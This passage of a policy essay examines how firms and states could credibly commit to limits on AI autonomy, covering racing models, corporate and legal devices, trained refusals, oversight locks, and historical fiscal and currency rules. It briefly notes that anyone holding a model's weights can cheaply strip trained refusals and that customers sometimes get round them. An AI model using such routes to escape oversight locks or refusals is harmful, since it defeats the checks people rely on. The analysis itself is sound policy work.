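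*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they continue to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, like the insurers who each lose 2 by automating. A firm that stayed out would still suffer from a disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

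The number of rivals also matters in the insurers' original game. Suppose an insurer that automates alone gains 2 from each rival that keeps the limit, and that each insurer earns 1 once all of them automate. If detection takes one year, the discount factor needed to sustain the limit is 0.5 with one rival, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four.

A firm can sometimes gain by committing to go slower, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. If the firm convinces its competitors that it will move cautiously and invest more in safety, they slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

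Whether rivals would respond this way is less certain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that it depends on the size of the leader's prize, Π, relative to B, the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, provided there is no catastrophe. If one of N equal labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so any prize is enough to make the other lab slow down. With three labs the prize must exceed 3 times B, and with five labs 15 times B.

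Even when rivals do slow down, the effect may be small. In Gan's main example, three labs each put half their computing power into research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three cut their research to almost nothing, it falls to 6%. The 75% comes from a scenario rather than a measurement, so the gap between 57% and 6% is more informative than either number.

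Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This supports the case for a law that binds every lab, like the one Amodei has proposed. But in Gan's model, each lab chooses a single speed for the whole period and so cannot punish a breach. The model therefore leaves out the threat of punishment that sustained cooperation between the two insurers.

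### When firms can keep pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously observe and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow with the distance above the threshold.

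In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always move at speed 1. Under pacing, firms that are both at the safety threshold move forward with it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait.

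Suppose both firms start on the threshold with a profit of 1 and discount the future at rate r. The two courses are worth:

- Pacing together: each firm's profit grows at g(α − β), so its value is 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- Racing together: each firm's profit grows at α − β, but a disaster may end it. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ, the value is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

The actual risk may rise as the firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the "effective hazard" as the constant λ that would make racing worth what it is actually worth. Pacing is at least as good as racing when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

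λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this level, permanent pacing breaks down because either firm can race alone and earn at least as much as it would if both raced. The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. Slowing down costs a firm α for each unit of capability it forgoes, but it regains β because its rival slows down too.

A firm that slows down alone does not regain β, so racing remains an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) until the effective hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the lower cutoff at 0.5 and the upper cutoff at 1. The discount rate r = 3 is about 30% a year if one unit of time is a decade.

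| Effective hazard per decade | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead would earn 0.340 by slowing down against a rival that never does, and 0.345 by racing. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

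Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.8 and the hazard above the threshold is constant, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Restraint also has to start early, because firms already far above the threshold would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and in the model they keep racing instead.

These results are the best theoretical support for the view that self-interested firms can restrain themselves without a regulator. They hold only if the firms are in real danger themselves and, in the middle range, expect restraint from each other. They also assume that each firm knows how capable the other is.

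### Restraint that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. It keeps that lead, because the rival cannot go faster than speed 1.

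If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about six years for a constant hazard of 0.9 per decade, and less than one year for a hazard of 0.6. These figures are illustrative, but they show that firms need to see each other's progress much sooner when the hazard is lower. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their internal progress.

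*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop, so stopping is closer to a permanent limit. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which the danger outweighs the gain from advancing further. A firm that stops at that point does not need to threaten its rival, because the rival then wants to stop too. But if firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

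Whether firms stop also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, and that the danger is high enough that either firm would stop if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, they could stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can then make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop.

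Detection costs money, but it doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its worked example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1 if they race openly. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if its rival catches it in time. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it, because its expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.496, slightly less than the 2.5 it gets by complying.

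That chance becomes more expensive to maintain because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheated after two years would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have less time to find the breach, so the countries have to pay for more inspections. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement, even if both have complied and nothing visible has changed. Halving the price of monitoring extends this period to about 32 months. The period is usually shorter when the two countries start closer together.

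### Voluntary agreements with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a simpler choice between following safety precautions and ignoring them. Ignoring them is cheaper and makes development s times as fast, but carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the careless firm's gains. When the final prize is large, two careless firms do better than two careful ones if s(1 − p) > 1. For example, if s = 1.5, both firms do better if both are careless, as long as p is below one third.

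Firms in the model tend to copy whichever competitors earn the most, so carelessness spreads when p is below 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, the firms mostly end up careless, even though they would be better off if all were careful. Han and colleagues then let pairs of firms agree to take precautions. If a firm signs and then cheats, either its partner or an institution slows it down as a penalty. Firms that refuse to sign face no penalty.

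One successful strategy in the lower part of this range is to sign, take precautions with others who sign, punish cheats and be careless with anyone who refuses. Firms that want to avoid precautions then gain little by staying out of the agreement. When the danger is low, most firms refuse to sign and carry on with work whose benefits outweigh its risks. A blanket penalty can discourage that work. The agreements are less reliable when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, and some firms then sign and cheat. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, also found that public voluntary commitments can delay the release of AI systems when firms can detect breaches.

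### From speed to a ban on a class of actions

Most of these models are about how fast firms develop AI or how much they spend on safety. A firm could keep a limit on autonomy while developing AI as fast as it liked.

The repeated game applies directly to insurers because it depends only on the payoffs and on how long a breach stays hidden. Much of Han and colleagues' model also fits, since its firms choose whether to follow a rule and a disaster falls on the firm that broke it. An insurer could face such a disaster if its faulty software wrongly refused thousands of claims. However, insurers compete year after year with no set end, so the model's large final prize has no obvious counterpart.

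The results on shared danger apply to limits on AI autonomy only if one party's breach endangers the others. A state that let software launch nuclear weapons would endanger its rivals and itself, so fear of disaster could help both sides keep a ban. Autonomous weapons are a mixed case, because the side that uses them gains an advantage in battle but both sides may risk accidental escalation. If an insurer automates refusals, the harm falls mainly on patients, who are not players in the game. Insurers therefore face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and need customers, courts or regulators to punish breaches.

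Breaches of a limit on autonomy are probably harder to detect than a burst of faster development. Large training runs need data centers that inspectors can count, but a firm can drop human review, or let it become nominal, without visible change. But a rival that discovers the breach may be able to automate within weeks if it already has the software. The firm that cheated would then lose its advantage sooner than a firm with a secret lead in capability, unless it had already won customers who could not easily leave.

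Pacing also differs from a permanent limit in letting firms advance as safety improves. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345. Halting forever is worth 1/r, or 0.333, which is less than racing, so firms willing to keep pace with safety would still abandon a permanent halt. Firms give up much less by banning one kind of action than by halting all development, so such a ban could survive where a halt would not. Even so, profit-driven competitors should find it easier to hold a limit that loosens as safety improves than a permanent one.

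## Legal analysis of devices that bind an organization

An insurer that has promised to keep its doctors will usually do so when rivals automate only if breaking the promise costs more than the doctors do. Contracts, charters, statutes and treaties can impose that cost, and a software lock can prevent the breach. These devices differ in who can enforce them and who can undo them. Who can undo them matters most for a permanent limit, because a device that a firm's own managers can cancel lasts only as long as they want it to.

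### Binding oneself and binding others

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone might want to give up an option. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller has to believe him. The bet would fail if the third party were a friend who would quietly forgive the debt. Schelling also thought that corporations benefit from being open to lawsuits, since nobody would lend to a company if no court could make it repay.

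The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. The wax kept them from hearing his orders to untie him.

Elster later doubted that groups bind themselves as individuals do. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. He also argued that nothing outside a society can hold it to its constitution the way Ulysses's crew kept him tied to the mast.

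Directors who adopt a limit on AI autonomy bind later directors, who never agreed to it and may look for a way out. A company is at least subject to outside courts and regulators. A state that limits its own weapons faces much less outside constraint, because it appoints the judges and can rewrite the law.

### Public pledges and customer contracts

A public pledge puts a firm's reputation at stake, but managers can withdraw the pledge with an announcement. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", featured in its 2004 prospectus for investors, had no legal force. A pledge can still create some legal risk in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers. These might include a billing firm that advertises human approval while its software acts alone. The commission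 would have no such case against a firm that openly announced it was ending human approval.

A customer can sue over a broken contract, but American courts usually order the party that broke it to pay damages, not to carry out its promise. They also refuse to enforce agreed damages that are far above a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss. This is a problem for the insurer that promised its partner hospitals $15 million a year if it dropped its doctors. If the hospitals would lose only $1 million, a court could strike out the clause as a penalty. The insurer and the hospitals also can't keep raising the damages to match the growing savings from automation unless the hospitals' losses grow too.

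The insurer and the hospitals can also change the contract whenever they both agree to. The insurer could offer the hospitals a discount in return for removing the clause. The patients bear most of the harm from wrong refusals, but they usually have no say in the change and no right to sue over it.

### Corporate charters and public benefit status

A corporation's charter is its founding legal document, and managers cannot change it alone. In Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote. A firm could write a limit on AI autonomy into its charter, which would make repeal slower and more public.

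Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders, not others the company affects, can sue to enforce this balance. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Unless the charter provides otherwise, holders of a majority of the voting stock can end the company's public benefit status.

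Public benefit status gives directors who keep an expensive limit on AI autonomy a defense against investors who sue over lost profits, but it doesn't require them to keep the limit. Anthropic's charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Directors could cite that purpose to justify keeping human control of weapons, or to justify dropping it once they judged the machines safer. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by ABC News, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

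### An outside trust or foundation

Public benefit status alone does not make directors accountable to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust a special class of stock that can elect directors. In the original design, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the trust could elect four of seven.

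The trustees can protect a limit by replacing directors who want to drop it. They do not decide on the limit themselves. Anthropic's IPO filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trust therefore helps only if the trustees value the limit and learn in time that the company plans to change it.

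Stockholders can amend Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic has confirmed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers, who wrote that a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers as "a kind of failsafe". Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), which relies on automated fact-checking, gives the threshold for one route as 85% of the voting power before the listing. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check these terms. The company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders are among those who can enforce the agreement, and some of these stockholders might profit from ending a limit.

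The October 2026 filing added further checks on the trust. It gave Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, enough to elect the other three directors. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a board committee can reject the trustees' choice for one of the trust's four seats and put the decision to an employee vote. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

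These arrangements make it hard for outside investors to force Anthropic to drop a limit, but they leave insiders free to drop it themselves. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that in the filing, Anthropic explained some of its plans for the trust's stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Such flexibility conflicts with a permanent commitment, though it may be sensible for a company that cannot predict its technology. Insiders may also face financial pressure to drop a limit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

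OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions before letting the restructuring proceed. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions. The attorneys general can enforce the arrangement and have no financial stake in it. However, largely the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company at the time of the restructuring, so the foundation had little independence from the company.

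### Bonds and liability

A firm can post a bond, which is money it deposits with a third party and agrees to forfeit if it breaks the limit. For a permanent limit, the bond has to exceed the value of all future savings from breaking it. If automation saves $10 million a year and the firm's discount factor is 0.9, those savings are worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or $100 million. A $50 million bond would not deter the firm, even though it is five times the yearly saving. If the saving doubles, the bond has to exceed $200 million. The third party must also never return the money, since the firm could otherwise wait for the refund and then automate.

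Legal liability makes mistakes expensive by letting people who are harmed sue for compensation, whether or not a human approved the decision. If an insurer's software makes fewer wrong refusals than its doctors, automating those decisions reduces its liability. Liability therefore suits a limit justified by the software's unreliability, because the pressure to keep the limit fades as the software improves. It does little to preserve a limit meant to last even after machines outperform people.

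Liability is also limited, since a company can lose no more than it owns, and its stockholders no more than they invested. If a firm causes a disaster that costs far more than its assets are worth, others will bear most of the cost. Legislatures can limit liability further by capping damages.

### California's SB 53 and other statutes

A statute can bind every competitor in a jurisdiction, so a firm that keeps the limit does not lose business there to a rival that drops it. This solves the insurers' prisoner's dilemma if the fines are large enough and someone detects breaches. The firm cannot repeal the statute itself, but it can lobby legislators, who can repeal most statutes by a simple majority.

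California's *SB 53* (2025) is a weaker kind of statute that turns part of a voluntary pledge into a legal duty. It requires the largest AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can sue to collect.

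The developer can still change the framework. SB 53 requires the developer to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

Suppose a developer's framework forbids its AI agents to change security settings unless an engineer approves. If the developer ignores this rule, it risks a fine under SB 53. If it deletes the rule on March 1 and publishes the new framework with its reasons by March 31, it has complied with the law's amendment procedure. SB 53 gives developers a reason to repeal a limit openly instead of breaking it in secret. Kydland and Prescott proposed a delay before rule changes take effect, but SB 53 lets developers publish a change after making it, so others have no time to react beforehand.

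A developer could also redefine the limit. It might count one engineer's approval of a whole week's changes as approval of each one, and decide that this reading is not a material modification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

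SB 53 helps expose hidden breaches. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of safety incidents and report violations to the attorney general, and it requires the largest developers to give those employees an anonymous internal channel. They may be the only people who know that an engineer approves changes without reading them.

The law leaves out much of what limits on autonomy would cover. It does not require a framework to include rules on human approval. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so California could not use it to preserve a limit that contradicts the terms of a Pentagon contract. The state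 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### Constitutions and treaties

A constitution can protect a limit from an ordinary majority. Amending the US Constitution usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and approval by 38 of the 50 states. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would affect certain principles, including human dignity. But judges still interpret the words, and a court could decide that a commander who launches a hundred drones has made a "human decision" about every target they find. The difficulty of changing the text makes this kind of redefinition more tempting.

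A treaty lets states bind one another, which supplies some of the outside enforcement that Elster thought societies lacked. The other parties enforce the treaty, and their main threat is usually to stop complying themselves. Many arms treaties let a state withdraw after three or six months' notice if the state itself judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Treaties can make punishment harder to block. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A divided council therefore could not have stopped the sanctions from returning.

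### Refusals and locks

A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, such as a request to attack a target that no person has approved. This training constrains customers more than the developer. Customers sometimes find ways around a refusal, but they cannot retrain a model that runs on the developer's servers. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can remove many trained refusals cheaply, as Patell and Guest note. The developer always has the weights, and it can also train a successor without the refusal.

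A visible constraint can still help its user. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who choose an AI to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma. With the two insurers' payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 and exploiting one earns 5. Some people are selfish. Others also value mutual cooperation for itself. If that is worth an extra 3 to them, they prefer cooperating with a cooperator (6) to exploiting one (5). Nobody can see which kind they are facing, so without AI the cooperative people cooperate only if they make up at least half the population.

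An AI that cannot exploit anyone can make cooperation possible even when cooperative people are in the minority, provided the other side can see which AI it is dealing with. But selfish people can also see the constraint and exploit it. They earn more, which in the model makes them more common, and the number of cooperative people falls until nobody chooses the constrained AI. Ao and Wu found that everyone may instead adopt the constrained version if users can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained. For a limit on AI autonomy, this suggests that it may not be enough for customers to prefer firms that require human approval, and that they may have to refuse to deal with other firms.

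A lock outside the model does not depend on the model's training. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "oversight layers", which let a person intervene in what an AI agent does. For example, an insurer's payment system could block any claim denial that lacks a doctor's digital signature. The insurer's software could then not deny a claim on its own. But whoever runs the payment system could remove the check, so the lock is more credible if the hospitals run that system.

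Nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorization. Patell and Guest point out that these locks constrain individual officers but not the military as a whole, which holds the codes. Locks built into AI chips could in principle be harder for an owner to remove, but the technology may take several years to develop.

### Trials of commitment contracts

Experiments with individuals show how many people accept a binding device when offered one. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank to survey 1,777 current or former customers. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. Of these, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account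 than in the control group.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher contract on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who signed deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those in the control group, and the difference was similar in surprise tests at 12 months. If the offer affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11).

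Both devices worked for many of those who chose them, but most people declined them, and those who accept may be unusually determined to change. Low take-up matters even more under competition, because an insurer that binds itself while most of its rivals refuse will lose business to them. A smoker's contract is just as useful if the neighbors keep smoking.

Individuals are a weak guide to firms for other reasons too. The smoker who signs the contract is also the person who later wants a cigarette and who benefits from quitting. In a firm, one set of directors may sign, a later set may want to get out, and the benefits may go to people outside the firm. The bank could also easily check compliance with a urine test for nicotine, whereas no comparable test can show whether a doctor really decided a claim.

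### What it would cost a state to be believed

States have much more at stake and fewer outsiders who can hold them to a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest imagine that the United States expects to develop AI that would let it overwhelm other countries at little risk to itself. A rival that fears this might attack first. The United States would then benefit from a credible promise never to threaten the rival's survival.

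Two things make such a promise hard to believe. The gain from breaking it would grow with American power, so a penalty that looks heavy today might later seem trivial. The people in charge would also change, and even the same people might want different things once they had overwhelming power.

In their model, a state cannot prove it is peaceful just by spending a lot of money on looking peaceful. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from domination and lose 50 in a war that its rival started. If paying 20 up front persuades the rival not to attack, the aggressive government pays, dominates later and ends up with 80. A peaceful government would also pay to avoid war, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces. A penalty imposed only if the government breaks its promise can change its decision, but the penalty has to be at least 100.

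To create a penalty that large, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest see several problems with this. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country with such powerful AI might be rich enough to accept the loss. The United States might also seize the chips by force, so the host would have to destroy them quickly.

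Patell and Guest also consider weapons locked so that they can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would need to verify that the locks were real and that the United States had no other weapons that could do the same job. Either side might try to fool the sensors that detect an attack. A lock that stops a missile from entering a certain country's airspace would be easier to trust, because it depends only on the missile's location. Another proposed mechanism would automatically cut power to important American military data centers if the United States struck first, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

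The strongest measures would require a country to give up some control over its own defense. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to do that today, and they are not sure it should. Less demanding measures include regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint and closer oversight by Congress. Each is weak alone, but together they might reassure a rival that is unsure whether the United States will gain such power or misuse it. The reassurance may need to last only until the rival catches up, which is much easier to achieve than a permanent commitment.

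Their discussion of war powers shows how a legal limit can lose its effect while its text stays the same. American law generally requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat "involving members of the armed forces" lasting more than a week. An attack by machines alone, or one that ended in a day, might not have required consultation.

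A promise that software will never launch a nuclear weapon should be easier to keep than a promise to forgo domination, because a state would gain far less by breaking it. It might be harder to verify, though, because inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to prove that no hidden program can order a launch.

### How the devices hold up against the four endings

Statutes, constitutional clauses and locks held by outsiders are the best protection against repeal, because the organization cannot remove them alone. None of them reliably stops the organization from redefining terms or complying in name only. If a law required a doctor to make every decision to refuse a claim, an insurer could still call some refusals "administrative closures" or have a doctor sign one every two seconds. A lock can verify that the doctor signed, but not that the doctor read the file. More precise wording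 can narrow these gaps, such as by defining a refusal as any decision not to pay. An outside trust could in principle object to both practices, but only if its trustees looked closely at how the insurer worked.

| Device | Who can undo it | Repeal | Breach | Redefinition | Nominal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Managers, by announcement | Open | Reputation at risk | Open | Open |
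| Customer contract | Both parties, by agreement | Costly until the contract ends | Damages | Depends on the wording | Mostly open |
| Limit written into a charter | The board and usually a majority of voting stock | Slower and public | Only stockholders can sue | Open | Open |
| Public benefit status | The board and usually a majority of voting stock | Open | Weak protection | Open | Open |
| Outside trust or foundation | Varies; for Anthropic's trust, a supermajority of stockholders | New directors can reverse it | New directors can stop it | Open unless trustees notice | Open unless trustees notice |
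| Posted bond | The parties to the bond | Costly if the bond is large enough | Costly if someone detects it | Depends on who judges | Mostly open |
| Liability | Legislature or courts | Open | Costly only if harm follows | Costly only if harm follows | Costly only if harm follows |
| SB 53 | The developer can amend its framework; the legislature can amend the law | Open, with published reasons | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Open if the change is not "material" | Mostly open; employees can report it |
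| Statute that sets the limit itself | Legislature, usually by simple majority | Closed to the firm | Penalties | Partly open | Mostly open |
| Constitutional clause | Usually a supermajority | Closed to ordinary majorities | Courts can intervene | Open through interpretation | Mostly open |
| Treaty | Often any party for itself, after notice | Delayed | Other parties can retaliate | Partly open | Mostly open |
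| Trained refusal | Anyone with the weights | Open to the developer | Harder for customers | Partly open | Open |
| Hardware or software lock | Whoever holds the keys or can replace the system | Closed if an outsider holds the keys | Blocked while the lock works | Harder if the boundary is simple | Open |

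## Historical evidence from fixed rules in other fields

Most legal devices for binding AI companies are too new to have much of a record. Governments, however, have long made supposedly lasting promises about budgets, currencies and constitutions, and researchers have counted how many they kept. Rules requiring a human operator in a cockpit or train cab are more like limits on AI autonomy, but there are only a few.

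### Budget rules in the European Union

In the late 1990s, EU governments agreed to limit their deficits and debts under the Stability and Growth Pact, so that one country's borrowing would not harm its neighbors. The best-known rule caps a government's yearly deficit at 3% of national income (GDP). Another requires debts above 60% of GDP to fall at a set pace. Of two later rules, one limits spending growth and the other limits the deficit after adjusting for booms and recessions. The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker*, a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, scores each country on all four rules every year. The scores are based only on the numerical limits, not on the many exceptions in the law.

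Between 1998 and 2021, governments complied with their fiscal rules slightly more than half the time. Countries with debts above 90% of GDP complied 33% of the time, compared with 67% for countries with debts below 60%. The governments that most needed restraint therefore complied least often, though the comparison is partly circular because breaking the rules adds to debt. Countries that had an independent fiscal watchdog before 2011 had compliance rates about 20 percentage points higher than the rest. The watchdogs may have helped, or countries that already cared about balanced budgets may have set them up sooner.

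In November 2003, EU governments declined to step up proceedings against Germany and France over their deficits. Two years later the EU revised its deficit rules to take account of recessions. There was a good case for the change, since the old rules could push a government to cut spending in a downturn. But the EU made it only after two of its largest members stood to gain, so it is hard to say whether the change was a justified revision or an erosion of the rules.

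Governments also used the leeway they were given. After 2011, officials treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed certain targets by no more than 0.5% of GDP, and the average miss then moved toward 0.5%. If an AI policy let software act alone in up to 5% of cases, the actual share might drift toward 5% in the same way.

A 2024 reform changed the pact's terms but kept its name. Under the tracker's definitions, a country with a debt of 120% of GDP previously had to cut the excess over 60% by a twentieth a year, or 3 percentage points. From 2025 it has to cut its debt by only 1 point a year. A government that cuts 1.5 points a year would have failed the old test but passes the new one. The old target may have been too harsh to be useful, but anyone who follows compliance with the "debt rule" without checking its definition will see an improvement even though the government's behavior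 hasn't changed.

The EU had also tried to make enforcement automatic. In 2012, 22 countries signed the Fiscal Compact, which required national mechanisms that would trigger budget corrections whenever a government strayed from its budget target. *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Jankovics and Busse) found that countries with better-designed mechanisms or more efficient governments complied better. The compact in effect ended with the 2024 reform. Under the new rules, only slightly more than a quarter of the national fiscal watchdogs surveyed for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) expected their country to fully respect its 2026 spending limit.

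### Fixed exchange rates

A government that pegs its currency promises to hold its value close to a fixed rate against another currency, and anyone can see immediately if it breaks that promise. In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates*, Obstfeld and Rogoff (1995) argued that rich countries' central banks have enough money to defend a peg against almost any attack by speculators. But if markets doubt that a bank will use that money, defending the peg can do great damage to the rest of the economy. Apart from some very small or oil-rich states, they counted only a handful of countries that had held a tight peg for five years or more.

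Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, tested that claim on 125 countries from 1973 to 2004. They counted a currency as pegged in a given year if its month-end rate stayed within 2% of a fixed value. Of the 398 pegs, 44% lasted only one year, 30% lasted at least five, and the median was two. But a peg that had survived three years had a better than 85% chance of surviving another year, and governments often restored a broken peg within a few years. Obstfeld and Rogoff had also written at a low point for long-lasting pegs. An average of 17 countries had a peg at least five years old in 1994–98, compared with 36 in 2000.

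Older pegs may survive because a promise grows stronger as people come to rely on it, or because steady governments keep their pegs while unsteady ones lose them early. Bleaney and Tian (2017), in *Are Fixed Exchange Rates Still a Mirage?*, found some support for the second explanation. Across countries, an older peg was less likely to be followed by a devaluation, but the effect disappeared when they compared each country only with itself at other times.

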